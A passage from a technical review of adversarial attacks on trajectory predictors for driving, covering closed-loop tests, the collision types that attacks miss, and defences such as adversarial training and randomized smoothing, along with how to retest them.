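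If only run 2 ends in a crash, the predictor is the likely cause. If run 1 also ends in a crash, the planner or the simulation probably has a problem unrelated to the attack. A crash in run 3 suggests that ordinary tracking noise may be enough to cause one. If the vehicle crashes in run 4, it would have crashed even with a perfect forecast for that car, so the other driver's behaviour or the planner is the more likely cause. Suppose 12 of 150 scenes end in a crash under attack. If 4 of them also crash in run 1 and another 3 crash in run 4, the attack on the predictor accounts for at most 5 of the crashes.

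In all four runs, the other vehicles should be able to react, and any emergency braking system should be switched on. The tester should also record who hit whom, the impact speed and the hardest braking. For false alarms, the deceleration that the following driver needs to avoid a crash is more informative than whether a crash occurred. A stop that requires the follower to brake at 2 m/s² is a nuisance, while one that requires 8 m/s² is dangerous even if the simulated driver brakes in time.

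Several closed-loop studies from 2026 support parts of this design. *KG-ASG*, whose method makes other vehicles drive dangerously, reports that attacks usually succeed less often in closed loop because the ego vehicle can brake, steer or change its timing. It warns against directly comparing open-loop and closed-loop success rates. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* reports collision rates every half second up to 6 s, which shows when a model begins to fail.

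*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) shows most clearly the risk of relying on open-loop results. It compared several sets of extra training data for two planners. One set, built from generic adversarial scenes, gave the planner DiffusionDrive its lowest collision rate on an open-loop adversarial test. In closed loop, the planner trained on that set crashed in 38.8% of runs, no better than without the extra data.

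None of these studies completes the chain for altered histories. The table shows what the tests described above include.

| Study | Alters the observed history | Vehicle replans as it drives | Other vehicles react | Result without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, AdvDO | yes | yes | no | not reported |
| Cao and colleagues, follow-up | yes | yes | no | not reported |
| Yu and colleagues | yes, through sensing | no closed-loop drive described | no | yes |
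| Li and colleagues, AETHER | no | yes | yes | all runs |

The missing test looks feasible with existing tools. The AETHER code is public, and the simulator already sends every planner the positions of all road users, although the four tested planners don't use them. A tester could connect a trajectory predictor and a planner to that data, alter one vehicle's recorded positions and run the four comparisons in reactive traffic.

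## Collision types and scenes the attacks do not reach

An attack can find only the collisions that its objective counts, its bounds allow and its test scenes make possible. For example, S-ATTack's 88% collision rate on D-Pool covers forecast collisions within 4.8 s between a pedestrian whose observed trajectory was altered and that pedestrian's neighbours. It does not measure forecast collisions between two of those neighbours, or between a pedestrian and a car.

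### Excluded, unreachable and untested collisions

S-ATTack measures distances only from the altered pedestrian, so it does not count collisions between two neighbours. If the alteration makes the forecasts for two neighbours collide, the search continues, and the case may count as a failure. To include such collisions, a tester has to change both the loss and the success rule.

A collision is unreachable if no history within the bounds makes the predictor forecast it. This depends on both the predictor and the size of the bounds, and a longer search doesn't help. For a given predictor, only wider bounds or a different choice of altered agents can make the collision reachable.

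A collision is untested if the objective would count it and the bounds may allow it, but nobody has run the attack on a suitable scene. For example, S-ATTack's losses would work for a car and a pedestrian at a crosswalk if the contact rule were changed, but Saadatnejad and colleagues ran them only on pedestrian data.

### What the attack studies cover

The table shows the coverage of the main attacks on observed histories.

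| Study | Altered agent | Collisions counted | Direction of impact | Impact speed | Scenes | Forecast length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saadatnejad and colleagues | one pedestrian | with any neighbour | not reported | not reported | recorded pedestrian scenes | 4.8 s |
| Schumann and colleagues, 2025 study | one car | with the ego vehicle | not reported | not reported | one simulated left turn | 1.2 s |
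| Cao and colleagues, AdvDO | one vehicle | ego vehicle with other vehicles, in planner tests | two examples, no counts | not reported | nuScenes city driving | 6 s |
| Zhang and colleagues | one vehicle | none | – | – | recorded driving | varies by dataset |
| Li and colleagues, DTP-Attack | one vehicle | none | – | – | nuScenes and Apolloscape | varies by dataset |

Every measured rate comes from altering one agent. None of the studies reports how many collisions were head-on, from the side or from behind, or how fast the agents were approaching each other. None counts collisions between a vehicle and a pedestrian, although predicting where pedestrians will go is one of the main reasons a car needs a predictor. The later journal version of the left-turn study adds datasets, which widens the range of scenes.

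The false-positive objective for vehicles is also limited to collisions with the ego vehicle. It excludes a forecast crash between two other cars, which could still make the ego vehicle brake or change lanes.

### How far a bounded change can move a forecast

A simple predictor that repeats each pedestrian's last step shows why distance matters. An attack that moves the last two observed points by ε in opposite directions can bring the forecast for step t closer to the other pedestrian by

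ε + 2εt = (2t + 1)ε.

With ε = 0.2 m, the attack can shift the forecast position by up to 5 m at step 12. With γ = 0.2 m, it can therefore close a gap of just under 5.2 m by the end of the forecast.

| Future step | Time | Largest gap, one agent altered | Largest gap, both altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 s | 1.6 m | 3.0 m |
| 6 | 2.4 s | 2.8 m | 5.4 m |
| 12 | 4.8 s | 5.2 m | 10.2 m |

Suppose two people walk side by side, 10 m apart, at the same speed. If the attack alters only one person's history, the forecasts stay at least 5 m apart, so this predictor cannot forecast a collision. If the attack alters both histories, the forecasts can meet at step 12.

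Neural predictors have no such simple limit, because they can respond more strongly to a small change or react when a neighbour crosses a distance threshold. To prove that a collision is unreachable, a tester needs a guaranteed limit on how far the forecast can move, which the smoothed predictors tested by Bahari and colleagues have. In 43% to 51% of their cases, no neighbour lay inside the region that the forecast could reach, so no input change totalling less than 0.1 m could make the forecast collide with a neighbour's recorded path.

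An unsuccessful search proves much less. Suppose an attack can shift a single coordinate by up to 0.2 m in either direction, and the gap between two forecasts changes as follows:

| Shift | −0.2 m | −0.1 m | 0 | +0.1 m | +0.2 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.8 m | 0.9 m | 1.0 m | 1.2 m | 0.1 m |

Gradient descent starts at zero, moves left because the gap shrinks in that direction, and stops at 0.8 m, so it never finds the collision at +0.2 m. More iterations would not help, but a second starting point might.

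Random sampling has a similar weakness, because an attacker needs only one perturbation that works and sampling can miss it. If 100 random perturbations cause no collision, a tester can be 95% confident only that fewer than 3% of such perturbations would cause one.

### Third agents, coordinated attacks and chains

The evidence for attacks through a third agent, and for attacks on both members of the colliding pair, is still only one illustration each. Scenario generation offers some indirect evidence on coordination. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) simulated scenes with one main adversary and ten background vehicles, then changed the paths of the background vehicles most relevant to the adversary and the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle crashed in 80.3% of scenes with two changed paths,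 82.0% with four and 78.1% with six.

Liu and colleagues suggest that six vehicles get in one another's way and make the ego vehicle more cautious. The differences are too small to show that four is the best number, but the results are no evidence that changing more vehicles steadily increases the danger. A coordinated attack on a predictor could behave differently, because it only has to change forecasts, and the altered vehicles don't need to compete for road space.

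Some of the background vehicles also block the ego vehicle's view of the adversary, so the predictor receives a history of the adversary with missing positions, or no history. Attacks that shift recorded positions by up to ε cannot reproduce these gaps, so they leave out hidden road users however many agents they alter.

S-ATTack also misses collisions caused by a chain of changes in the forecasts. Suppose an attack moves pedestrian A's forecast towards B, and the predictor moves B's forecast out of the way and into D's. S-ATTack would count this as a failure because A collides with nobody, even though the altered history caused a predicted collision. In a scene with five pedestrians, S-ATTack checks only the four pairs that include A. Checking all ten pairs after each attack would catch the collision between B and D without extra predictor runs.

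Testing what happens after a first impact is harder. The usual predictors don't model contact, so two forecast paths can cross and continue unchanged. A tester can report that one altered history led to several predicted contacts, but would need a physical simulation to study a pile-up. Some scenario generators, such as KG-ASG, are designed to avoid such cases.

### Impact speed

A collision rate counts a gentle bump and a head-on crash equally. If a car travelling at 15 m/s runs into the back of one travelling at 13 m/s, their relative speed is 2 m/s. If they meet head-on at the same speeds, it is 28 m/s. The energy of their relative motion grows with the square of relative speed, so it is 196 times as large in the head-on crash.

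A tester can estimate this speed from the forecasts that the attack already produces. If A moves by the vector ΔA and B by ΔB during the step in which they make contact, their relative speed is

‖ΔA − ΔB‖ / Δt.

For example, two pedestrians who each move 0.56 m in 0.4 s have a relative speed of 2.8 m/s if they walk towards each other, and zero if they walk side by side.

Saadatnejad and colleagues suggest extending their attack to account for collision speed. The loss could, for example, reward a higher relative speed once two forecasts come close. This might lower the success rate, because the easiest collisions to produce may be slow ones between people already walking close together. The forecast collisions that remained would be more serious.

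Scenario generators can already respond to requests for fast or slow crashes. *LD-Scene* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn a written request into a loss function that guides traffic generation. The requested collision occurred in 30.63% of scenes for a low-speed collision, 39.33% for a high-speed collision while overtaking, and 40.75% for a general request.

These rates don't measure how accurately the method controls impact speed. Peng and colleagues report the adversary's acceleration, which rose with the requested intensity, but not the speed at impact. A car can accelerate hard and still hit another car moving at almost the same speed. A tester who needs high-speed cases should measure the impact speed of each crash instead of relying on the requested intensity.

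### Groups

A collision test can register false collisions when people walk close together, and it can also miss serious mistakes about a group when the predictor forecasts no contact. For example, a parent and child approach a crosswalk together and both stop, but the predictor forecasts that the child will continue into the road. The two forecast paths move apart, so the result counts as safer under S-ATTack.

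Saadatnejad and colleagues leave grouping to future work. A basic test could take pairs who stay within 1 m of each other throughout the recording and search for a small change that makes their forecasts separate by more than 3 m. The tester would need to compare the result with how often forecasts separate without an attack, since predictors may split groups even on ordinary data. Some pairs may be strangers who happen to walk side by side, so recordings with labelled groups would be better.

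### What the recordings leave out

Tests on the pedestrian benchmarks cover only a short time. Each case lasts about 8 s, including a 4.8 s forecast, during which someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers 6.7 m. Two people walking straight towards each other at that speed therefore cannot meet within the forecast if they start it more than about 13.4 m apart, unless the predictor forecasts that they will speed up. A longer forecast would include more encounters, but predictions become less certain with time.

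The left-turn study is much narrower in scope, because all its cases come from one kind of encounter. Schumann and colleagues recommend testing more varied scenes, such as those in nuScenes, and studying how forecast length affects the predicted collision rate.

Driving datasets offer more variety but few crashes. The nuScenes dataset has 1,000 scenes of 20 s each, or about 5.5 hours of driving in Boston and Singapore. Cao and colleagues note that almost all existing datasets contain only safe scenarios. Safe scenes are enough for a false-positive test, which checks whether an attack can make the predictor forecast a crash where there is none. A false-negative test needs a scene with a crash, which researchers have to supply.

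The shortage also affects training. A predictor trained only on safe driving has had little chance to learn what happens before a crash. If it fails to forecast one, the cause may be missing training data rather than sensitivity to small perturbations.

### Building crashes of a chosen type

Scenario generators can supply the missing crashes by changing what vehicles do next. *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction* (Chen, Kung and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to build COLLIDE, a dataset of 8,586 collisions based on safe nuScenes scenes. It covers five collision types, chosen from US crash statistics, and the impacts occur 4.5 to 9 s after the generated motion starts.

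Each case started from the ego vehicle's recorded position at a future moment. Another vehicle was placed against it at the angle for the chosen collision type, and a smooth curve joined that vehicle's current position to the point of impact. The case was discarded if the new path left the road or hit another road user first.

Chen and colleagues also trained a model to generate a collision of the type and at the time a user specifies. It first predicts the positions and headings of the two vehicles at impact, then generates a path to that point. The table shows how often the vehicles collided and, among those collisions, how often the angle was within 10° of the requested type. The fourth column is the product of these rates, which is the share of requests that met both conditions. The last column gives the collision rate when the PDM planner controlled the ego vehicle.

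| Requested type | Collided | Correct angle, among collisions | Collided at the correct angle | Collided with PDM driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change (about 20°) | 73% | 62% | 45% | 19% |
| Opposite direction (about 180°) | 77% | 90% | 69% | 37% |
| Rear-end (about 0°) | 84% | 87% | 73% | 76% |
| Junction crossing (about 90°) | 81% | 84% | 68% | 18% |
| Left turn across path (about 90°) | 90% | 76% | 68% | 39% |

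The paper gives averages of 81% for collisions and 81% for the correct angle, so about 65% of requests produced a collision at the correct angle. This is still far higher than the 11% to 25% collision rates of the three older generators that Chen and colleagues adapted for comparison.

The angle alone cannot confirm every collision type. Junction crossings and left turns across a path differ in how the vehicles approach the junction, but both end at about 90°, so a generated junction crossing could count as correct when the user asked for a left turn. The evaluation also does not score timing. The method is designed to reach the impact point at the requested moment, but the vehicles may touch earlier, so a tester should check the time of contact.

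COLLIDE covers much more than the existing attacks on predictors. The left-turn attack corresponds to only one of COLLIDE's five collision types. But COLLIDE doesn't include pedestrians, and each case has only one attacking vehicle.

### Ten types, including some unlikely ones

Hao, Cui and colleagues (2024) use a finer classification in *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors*. They trained a simulated driver to cause collisions while behaving like the human drivers in recorded traffic, and compared it with one rewarded only for being adversarial. They then grouped the collisions by the vehicles' relative positions, speeds and steering, and assigned them to ten types by direction of impact.

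Types 0 to 6 are classed as natural. Types 7 to 9 are classed as "counter-intuitive" and include T-shaped collisions, rear-to-rear collisions and impacts from behind at extremely high speed. The human-like driver caused only natural collisions, so it covered at most seven of the ten types. The other driver also caused counter-intuitive collisions, and it hit the vehicle under test more often, in 62.84% of simulations compared with 42.17%.

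Many of the other driver's extra crashes may have depended on movements that real drivers rarely make, so the human-like driver's lower collision rate does not make it a worse test. The human-like driver's accelerations ranged from −4.94 to 6.25 m/s², while the other driver's ranged from −6.69 to 10.58 m/s².

Which collision types count as natural is still debatable. Hao and colleagues treat T-shaped collisions as unnatural, but COLLIDE includes right-angle collisions at junctions because they are common in crash statistics. These collisions are unlikely between cars on the same motorway but ordinary at a crossroads, so a tester who discards them everywhere would leave out one of the main dangers at junctions. It would be better to decide which collisions are plausible for each type of road separately.

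The method also doesn't let a user request one of the ten types, so it has no control accuracy to compare with COLLIDE's. Its classification is most useful for labelling collisions after a test and finding the types that never occurred.

### Why a crash does not identify a weak predictor

Chen and colleagues tested their generated scenes on three planners, which crashed in 29%, 30% and 39% of cases on average. None of these planners used a learned trajectory predictor. PDM, which had the highest rate, assumes every other vehicle will keep its current velocity. Its crashes can show that this assumption is dangerous, but they give no evidence about Trajectron++ or AgentFormer.

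Adding a learned predictor would not be enough to resolve this on its own. At the start of a generated scene, the attacking vehicle has the same history as in the original recording, but it goes on to hit the ego vehicle instead of passing safely. A predictor that returns one path cannot be right about both futures, so failing to forecast the crash at that moment is not necessarily an error. A predictor that returns many samples could reasonably give the crash a small probability.

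The result becomes more informative as the vehicle starts to change course. A tester could run the predictor every 0.5 s and record when it first forecasts the collision. A predictor that first forecasts it 4 s before impact gives the ego vehicle more time to react than one that does so 1 s before. If the predictor looks only 6 s ahead, it cannot forecast a crash that is 9 s away until 3 s have passed.

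Other parts of the driving system can also cause a crash. Liu and colleagues recreated one of their scenes on a closed road, with a pedestrian emerging from behind an obstacle. The test vehicle failed to react in time in 11 of 15 runs. Because the pedestrian was hidden at first, even a perfect predictor might have had too little history of their movement to help.

### Choosing scenes and reporting the gaps

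A tester cannot cover every possible collision, but can make the choice of scenes systematic and report what is missing:

1. **Divide the possible tests into cells.** For vehicles, a manageable grid might have three choices of altered history (one of the colliding pair, both, or a third agent), five collision types, two ranges of impact speed and three ranges of time to collision. That gives 3 × 5 × 2 × 3 = 90 cells. For pedestrians, replace the vehicle types with head-on, crossing and same-direction encounters, and test groups separately.
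2. **Fill the cells from recordings first.** Choose a fixed number of initially safe scenes for each cell, without looking at how the predictor performs on them. Otherwise common encounters will dominate the total.
3. **Add generated scenes where recordings are missing.** Report their results separately, and check that each generated path is drivable. For a false-negative test, also run the predictor on the unaltered history.
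4. **Run the attack from several starting points.** Check all pairs for contact, and record the smallest gap in every failed search. A gap of 0.25 m deserves another attempt much more than one of 8 m.
5. **Classify each collision by what happened.** If an attack aimed at a rear-end collision produces a side impact, count it as a side impact and keep a note of the original target.
6. **Give every cell a status.** The table lists the five possibilities.

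| Status | What to report |
|---|---|
| Excluded by the objective | the collisions that the success rule does not count |
| Proved unreachable | the bound and the calculation or guarantee |
| Not tested | the reason, such as no suitable scenes |
| Tested, no collision found | number of scenes, starting points and iterations, and the smallest gap |
| Collision found | successes out of initially safe scenes, impact speed and time of contact |

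A table cell that shows no successes should still give the number of scenes tested. If an attack fails in all 20 scenes, its true success rate on similar scenes could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. With 100 scenes, the limit falls to 3%. Both figures apply only to that attack, since an attack with a stronger search might succeed in the same scenes.

The overall collision rate should appear next to the number of cells it covers. If a tester runs 30 of the 90 cells and finds collisions in 12% of their scenes, the report should give the 12% and say that 60 cells were not tested. If every cell had the same number of scenes, counting the untested cells as zeros would lower the rate to 4% and make the predictor look safer only because the test was incomplete.

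## Repairing the predictor and testing again

A developer whose predictor forecasts collisions under attack can retrain it on attacked histories, average its forecasts over noisy copies of the input, or add a rule that keeps predicted paths apart. Any of these can lower the rate of predicted collisions, but they can also worsen forecasts on unattacked inputs or remove warnings of real collisions, and the collision rate doesn't measure either problem.

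### Training on attacked histories

Adversarial training adds attacked examples to the training data. It searches for the perturbation R that most increases the current model's error, then adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce that error:

min over θ of max over R of L(f_θ(X + R), Y), where no offset in R exceeds ε.

Here L is the prediction error and Y is the recorded future. The attack has to run again as the parameters change, because perturbations that worked against the old model may fail against the new one, and others may start to work.

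Saadatnejad and colleagues tried this on D-Pool with ε = 0.03 m. They continued training the finished model on a mix of the original data and S-ATTack examples. For comparison, they trained another copy with random noise.

| Version of D-Pool | ADE / FDE | Collision rate, no attack | Collision rate, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.57 / 1.23 m | 7.3% | 37.3% |
| Trained with random noise | 0.57 / 1.23 m | 7.5% | 36.1% |
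| Trained with S-ATTack examples | 0.60 / 1.28 m | 6.5% | 14.7% |

The attack caused new collisions in about 32% of the initially safe cases for the original model, but only 9% after adversarial training. Adversarial training also raised ADE by 3 cm. The collision rate without an attack fell from 7.3% to 6.5%, but this drop is much less certain because the study gives no error estimate.

Training on random noise probably failed because such noise rarely resembles an attack, so it does little to prepare the model for the worst case. Nine past positions have 18 coordinates, and a random perturbation in 18 dimensions typically has only about a quarter of its length (1/√18) along any one harmful direction.

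Saadatnejad and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves a model's social understanding. But a model that relied less on the last observed points would also resist the attack better, even if it used no information about other people.

The perturbations in the trial were also less than a sixth of the 0.2 m bound in the main S-ATTack experiment. One illustration shows the retrained model withstanding a larger perturbation, but the paper reports no collision rate for it at 0.2 m. The paper does not specify whether the 14.7% comes from a fresh attack on the retrained model or from perturbations made for the original, which would be a much easier test.

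### Predictors that sample several futures

Many predictors draw a random code for each forecast, and the code determines which future they predict, such as whether a car turns or waits. The gradient that an attack follows may therefore change direction from one draw to the next, so the attack finds weak perturbations and the model trains on them.

In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, Cao and colleagues solve this with what they call a deterministic attack, which fixes the code at its most likely value. The model still samples different futures when it makes forecasts.

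They also found that a model trained on noisy inputs can learn to ignore them. They showed this by training a model to complete handwritten digits from their top-left quarter. After training on adversarial noise, it drew much the same digit regardless of the input. A trajectory predictor that did this would resist every attack on the history, but its forecasts would be useless.

To prevent this, their method, RobustTraj, combines three terms:

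L(X + δ, Y) + L(X, Y) + 0.1 × ‖h(X + δ) − h(X)‖.

The first term is the error on the attacked history, where δ is the perturbation, and the second is the error on the original history. The third penalises changes in h, the model's internal summary of the history. The researchers also use a vehicle model to generate extra training paths, pushing cars forwards, backwards, left or right while keeping them away from other road users.

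RobustTraj was tested on nuScenes. The table gives the average displacement error (ADE) of the best of five samples, with past positions shifted by up to 1 m.

| Training method | AgentFormer, no attack / attacked | Social-GAN, no attack / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.86 / 8.57 m | 4.80 / 20.15 m |
| Standard adversarial training | 2.56 / 6.81 m | 6.55 / 14.63 m |
| RobustTraj | 1.95 / 2.86 m | 5.07 / 6.94 m |

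Most of the added robustness came from the deterministic attack. In a smaller version of AgentFormer, standard adversarial training left an attacked error of 9.20 m. Making the attack deterministic by holding the latent code fixed reduced this to 4.35 m, and the other components together reduced it to 3.82 m. Those components mattered more for accuracy without an attack, lowering that error from 2.55 m to 2.11 m.

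These attacks had no limits on motion. At nuScenes' interval of 0.5 s, shifting positions by 1 m in alternating directions adds 16 m/s² of acceleration, which no ordinary car can manage. The researchers therefore also used an older attack whose motion limits came from recorded driving. Under that attack, the ordinary AgentFormer's error was 3.34 m and RobustTraj's was 2.21 m, so the repair still helped, but it reduced the error by much less than it had under the unlimited attacks.

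In the planner test described earlier, the retrained model avoided all 10 of the ordinary model's collisions. Even if those 10 were a fair sample of such cases, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%. Cao and colleagues also report a 100% reduction in serious accidents, including driving off the road, but they give counts only for collisions.

### Which attacks to train on

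In *AdvDO*, Cao and colleagues compared two versions of AgentFormer, one trained on their drivable attacks and the other on an older statistics-based attack, which sometimes produces paths no car could follow. Under the AdvDO attack, the ordinary model's ADE was 3.39 m. Training on AdvDO lowered it to 2.54 m, while training on the statistics-based attack lowered it only to 2.81 m.

The second version had a larger error than the ordinary model even under the statistics-based attack it had trained on (2.72 m, compared with 2.34 m). Cao and colleagues suggest that the unrealistic paths caused this.

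Realism may be the reason, but the statistics-based attack was also weaker, adding 0.51 m to the ordinary model's error where AdvDO added 1.56 m. Only 10% of the statistics-based attack's paths broke the curvature limit. Both retrained versions also became worse at ordinary forecasting, with miss rates of 37.8% and 35.1% instead of 28.2%, which could hide any protection they gained. To isolate the effect of realism, a tester could train on drivable and undrivable attacks that add the same error.

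The paper's headline claim is that training improved robustness by 54%. That figure appears to be the share of the attack's added error that training removed, 0.85 m out of 1.56 m. Total error under attack fell by only 25%. RobustTraj's 46% improvement is a fall in total error, so it is not comparable to the 54%.

The goal of the training attack also matters. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, trained the vehicle predictor LaneGCN on one attack at a time and tested it on three: one that maximises ADE, one that pushes the forecast sideways and one that pushes it forwards. The table gives the error that each attack aims to increase.

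| LaneGCN trained on | ADE attack | Sideways attack | Forward attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 5.17 m | 1.58 m | 3.59 m |
| ADE attack | 3.76 m | 0.83 m | 2.66 m |
| Sideways attack | 4.28 m | 0.59 m | 3.01 m |
| Forward attack | 3.33 m | 0.60 m | 1.64 m |

Training on the sideways attack cut the sideways error by 63% but the forward error by only 16%. A developer who retested only with the sideways attack would greatly overestimate how well the repair worked. Training on the forward attack worked best overall, and it protected against the ADE attack better than training on the ADE attack did.

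Jiao and colleagues' own method gives the model separate internal features for the direction of a manoeuvre and for the time gap to the car ahead. With this addition, training on the sideways attack cut the forward error by a third. On average across the three kinds of training, the method raised the error on unattacked data from 1.43 m to 1.75 m, while standard adversarial training raised it to 1.67 m.

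The study did not measure collisions. It also shifted past positions by up to 1 m but kept the recorded future as the correct answer, on the grounds that the change was small. If a car could no longer reach that future from its altered past, the model was trained to make a wrong forecast.

### Averaging over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing leaves the predictor as it is and runs it on many noisy copies of the history. In its simplest form, the output is the average of the N forecasts:

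g(X) = (1/N) Σᵢ f(X + eᵢ),

where each eᵢ is random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

Averaging the forecasts from noisy copies of the input works best against a narrow flaw. Suppose a forecast jumps by 2 m only when the last observed point moves between 0.18 m and 0.20 m to the left. An attack can place the point in that range, but with noise of σ = 0.25 m, only about 3% of the noisy copies land there, so the average forecast moves by about 6 cm instead of 2 m.

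Smoothing doesn't change the forecast if the forecast changes in proportion to the input. For a predictor that repeats the last step, for example, the errors from the noise cancel out and the average equals the original forecast. S-ATTack relies heavily on the last few observed points, so some of its effect may remain after smoothing.

*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann et al., 2026) tested two vehicle predictors, Trajectron++ and ADAPT, on L-GAP and the roundabout recordings from the rounD dataset. It used control-action attacks on ADE with displacement limits of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 m. The smoothed models averaged their predictions over 20 noisy copies of the input, with noise added either to positions or to the car's controls.

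The table shows the setting the researchers single out for each predictor, with σ = 0.25 m and no retraining. Each cell gives the ADE before and after smoothing.

| Predictor and data | Noise added to | No attack | Attack up to 0.25 m | Attack up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | positions | 0.473 / 0.471 m | 0.663 / 0.637 m | 2.057 / 2.020 m |
| Trajectron++, rounD | positions | 0.116 / 0.341 m | 4.989 / 1.405 m | 6.335 / 2.708 m |
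| ADAPT, L-GAP | controls | 1.169 / 1.164 m | 1.867 / 1.509 m | 2.952 / 1.428 m |
| ADAPT, rounD | controls | 0.537 / 0.494 m | 0.655 / 0.541 m | 0.747 / 0.569 m |

The gains range from almost nothing to more than 70%. Smoothing produced the largest gain for Trajectron++ at the roundabouts, but it also caused the largest increase in error on unattacked inputs, nearly tripling it. Every setting raised this error to at least 2.6 times its original value, although the abstract describes the method as not compromising accuracy.

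Training Trajectron++ with noisy controls as well gave a better balance at the roundabouts, with an error of 0.376 m without an attack and 0.487 m under the 0.25 m attack. However, adding control noise with σ = 1 m only at test time raised the error under that attack from 4.989 m to 10.604 m. Developers should choose noise settings on separate data, because the best result in a large table of settings is partly due to luck.

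The study measured only average displacement error (ADE), so it doesn't establish whether smoothing prevents predicted collisions. It also doesn't specify whether the attack took the smoothing into account. If the attack targeted the original predictor, the figures may overstate the protection, as happened with the simpler polynomial filter on D-Pool.

Averaging could also hide a real danger. Suppose 10% of a predictor's sampled futures show a car turning across the ego vehicle's path, and the rest show it waiting. If each smoothed sample averages 20 independent draws, it typically combines two turns with 18 waits, and the resulting path moves forward slightly and stops, so the warning is lost. A tester should count the colliding samples before and after smoothing.

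In *TrajRS*, Zhang and colleagues avoid mixing different futures by grouping all the sampled paths and choosing an existing path from the middle of each group. On the ETH and UCY pedestrian data, raising σ from 0.1 m to 1 m hardly changed the error of Trajectron++ (0.28 m to 0.26 m), but raised MemoNet's from 0.23 m to 0.59 m. Computing their robustness guarantee requires the true future and 10,000 noisy copies per case, so it can certify a test result but not a prediction made while driving.

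Bahari and colleagues counted collisions and found that, without an attack, smoothing changed the collision rates of their three predictors by at most half a percentage point, so it did little to prevent ordinary predicted collisions. Its benefit is that it limits how far an attack can move the forecast.

That limit comes from the spread of the noisy forecasts. If the input can change by at most R in total, the median forecast for each coordinate must stay between the percentiles Φ(−R/σ) and Φ(R/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With R = 0.1 m and σ = 0.2 m, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. More noise brings the percentiles closer together but makes the forecast less accurate.

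The published code calculates these percentiles from 100 copies without allowing for sampling error, so the limits are estimates. They also apply only when one agent's history changes. When Bahari and colleagues added noise to every agent, the average limit on EqMotion's final position grew from 0.99 m to 1.21 m. Processing 100 copies took under 0.1 s on one graphics card, so speed is less of a problem.

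### Rules that keep predicted paths apart

A developer can also build collision avoidance into the model. The Social Force model does this with repulsive forces that grow as pedestrians approach each other. It forecast almost no collisions in the transfer tests but was somewhat less accurate. Saadatnejad and colleagues suggest combining such physical models with neural networks.

A simpler version checks the network's output and pushes apart any two paths that come within γ of each other. If this correction always succeeds, the predicted collision rate is zero under every attack, but the network itself may be just as vulnerable as before.

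The rule also removes correct warnings. Suppose a test has 1,000 encounters, 10 of which end in a real collision. The predictor forecasts 8 of those and gives 90 false alarms. After the developer adds the rule, the predicted collision rate falls from 9.8% to zero, which looks like a complete repair, but the number of missed collisions rises from 2 to 10.

Attackers may be able to exploit the rule. If an altered history places A's forecast beside B's, the rule moves B's forecast, perhaps into the ego vehicle's lane or out of it. The attacker has then changed B's forecast without needing the network to react to A.

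A strict rule against forecast collisions is reasonable for simulating crowds, where collisions are almost always errors. In a vehicle, however, a forecast collision may be a warning of a real one. The vehicle's planner should at least receive the network's original forecast alongside the corrected one, so that it can still brake when the two disagree.

Penalizing predicted collisions during training carries a milder form of the same risk. Since driving datasets contain few crashes, nearly every collision the model forecasts in training is a mistake, and it may learn never to forecast one. Adversarial training against false-positive attacks could have the same effect. None of the repairs above was tested on real collisions.

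### How to retest

A retest has to compare the original and repaired models on the same scenes, with the same contact rule, forecast length and perturbation bound. These scenes should not have been used for training or for choosing settings.

1. Attack the repaired model afresh, from several starting points. Replay the old perturbations as well, but report them separately. They show whether the known failures are gone, while the fresh attack searches for new ones.
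2. Let the attack account for the defence. Against smoothing, average the gradient over many noisy copies at each step. With 20 copies and 100 steps, that takes 2,000 predictor runs per search. For a model with a random code, fix the code or average over several.
3. Add an attack that needs no gradients, such as particle swarm search or the yes-or-no search of Li and colleagues. This matters most for hand-written rules, which can make the gradient vanish.
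4. Raise ε until the attack succeeds almost everywhere. If it still fails when past positions can move by several metres, the search is probably broken or the model is ignoring the history. A strict avoidance rule will also give this result, so test the network without the rule too.
5. Use attacks and collision types that played no part in the repair. If training used crossing and rear-end collisions, test head-on ones. Include attacks through a third agent, and list the cells that remain untested.
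6. Add scenes that end in a real collision, from recordings or from a generator. Run them without an attack and with a false-negative attack. Fix in advance how early the predictor has to give the warning, for example 2 s before impact, and how many of its samples must collide to count as one.
7. Repeat the repair with several random starting values for the network. One lucky training run can look like a good method.

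The results belong in one table, shown below with invented figures. False alarms are given as a share of safe scenes, and missed collisions as a share of scenes with a real collision.

| Model | ADE | False alarms, no attack / attacked | Missed collisions, no attack / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.57 m | 7% / 37% | 20% / 45% |
| Retrained | 0.60 m | 6% / 15% | 22% / 28% |
| Original with a strict rule | 0.62 m | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |

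The strict rule produces by far the fewest false alarms, but it makes the predictor useless for warning of a crash. The retrained model is the best choice here, unless the rise in missed collisions from 20% to 22% is not due to chance.

With 100 collision scenes, a miss rate of 20% has a margin of error of about ±8 percentage points, so the two models' miss rates alone can't show whether retraining made the predictor miss more collisions. The tester should compare the models scene by scene. If the retrained model misses two collisions that the original predicted and predicts none that the original missed, the evidence of harm is weak, but those two scenes are worth examining. If it misses 12 that the original predicted and predicts 10 that the original missed, retraining has changed which collisions the model predicts, and the developer needs more crash scenes before deploying it.
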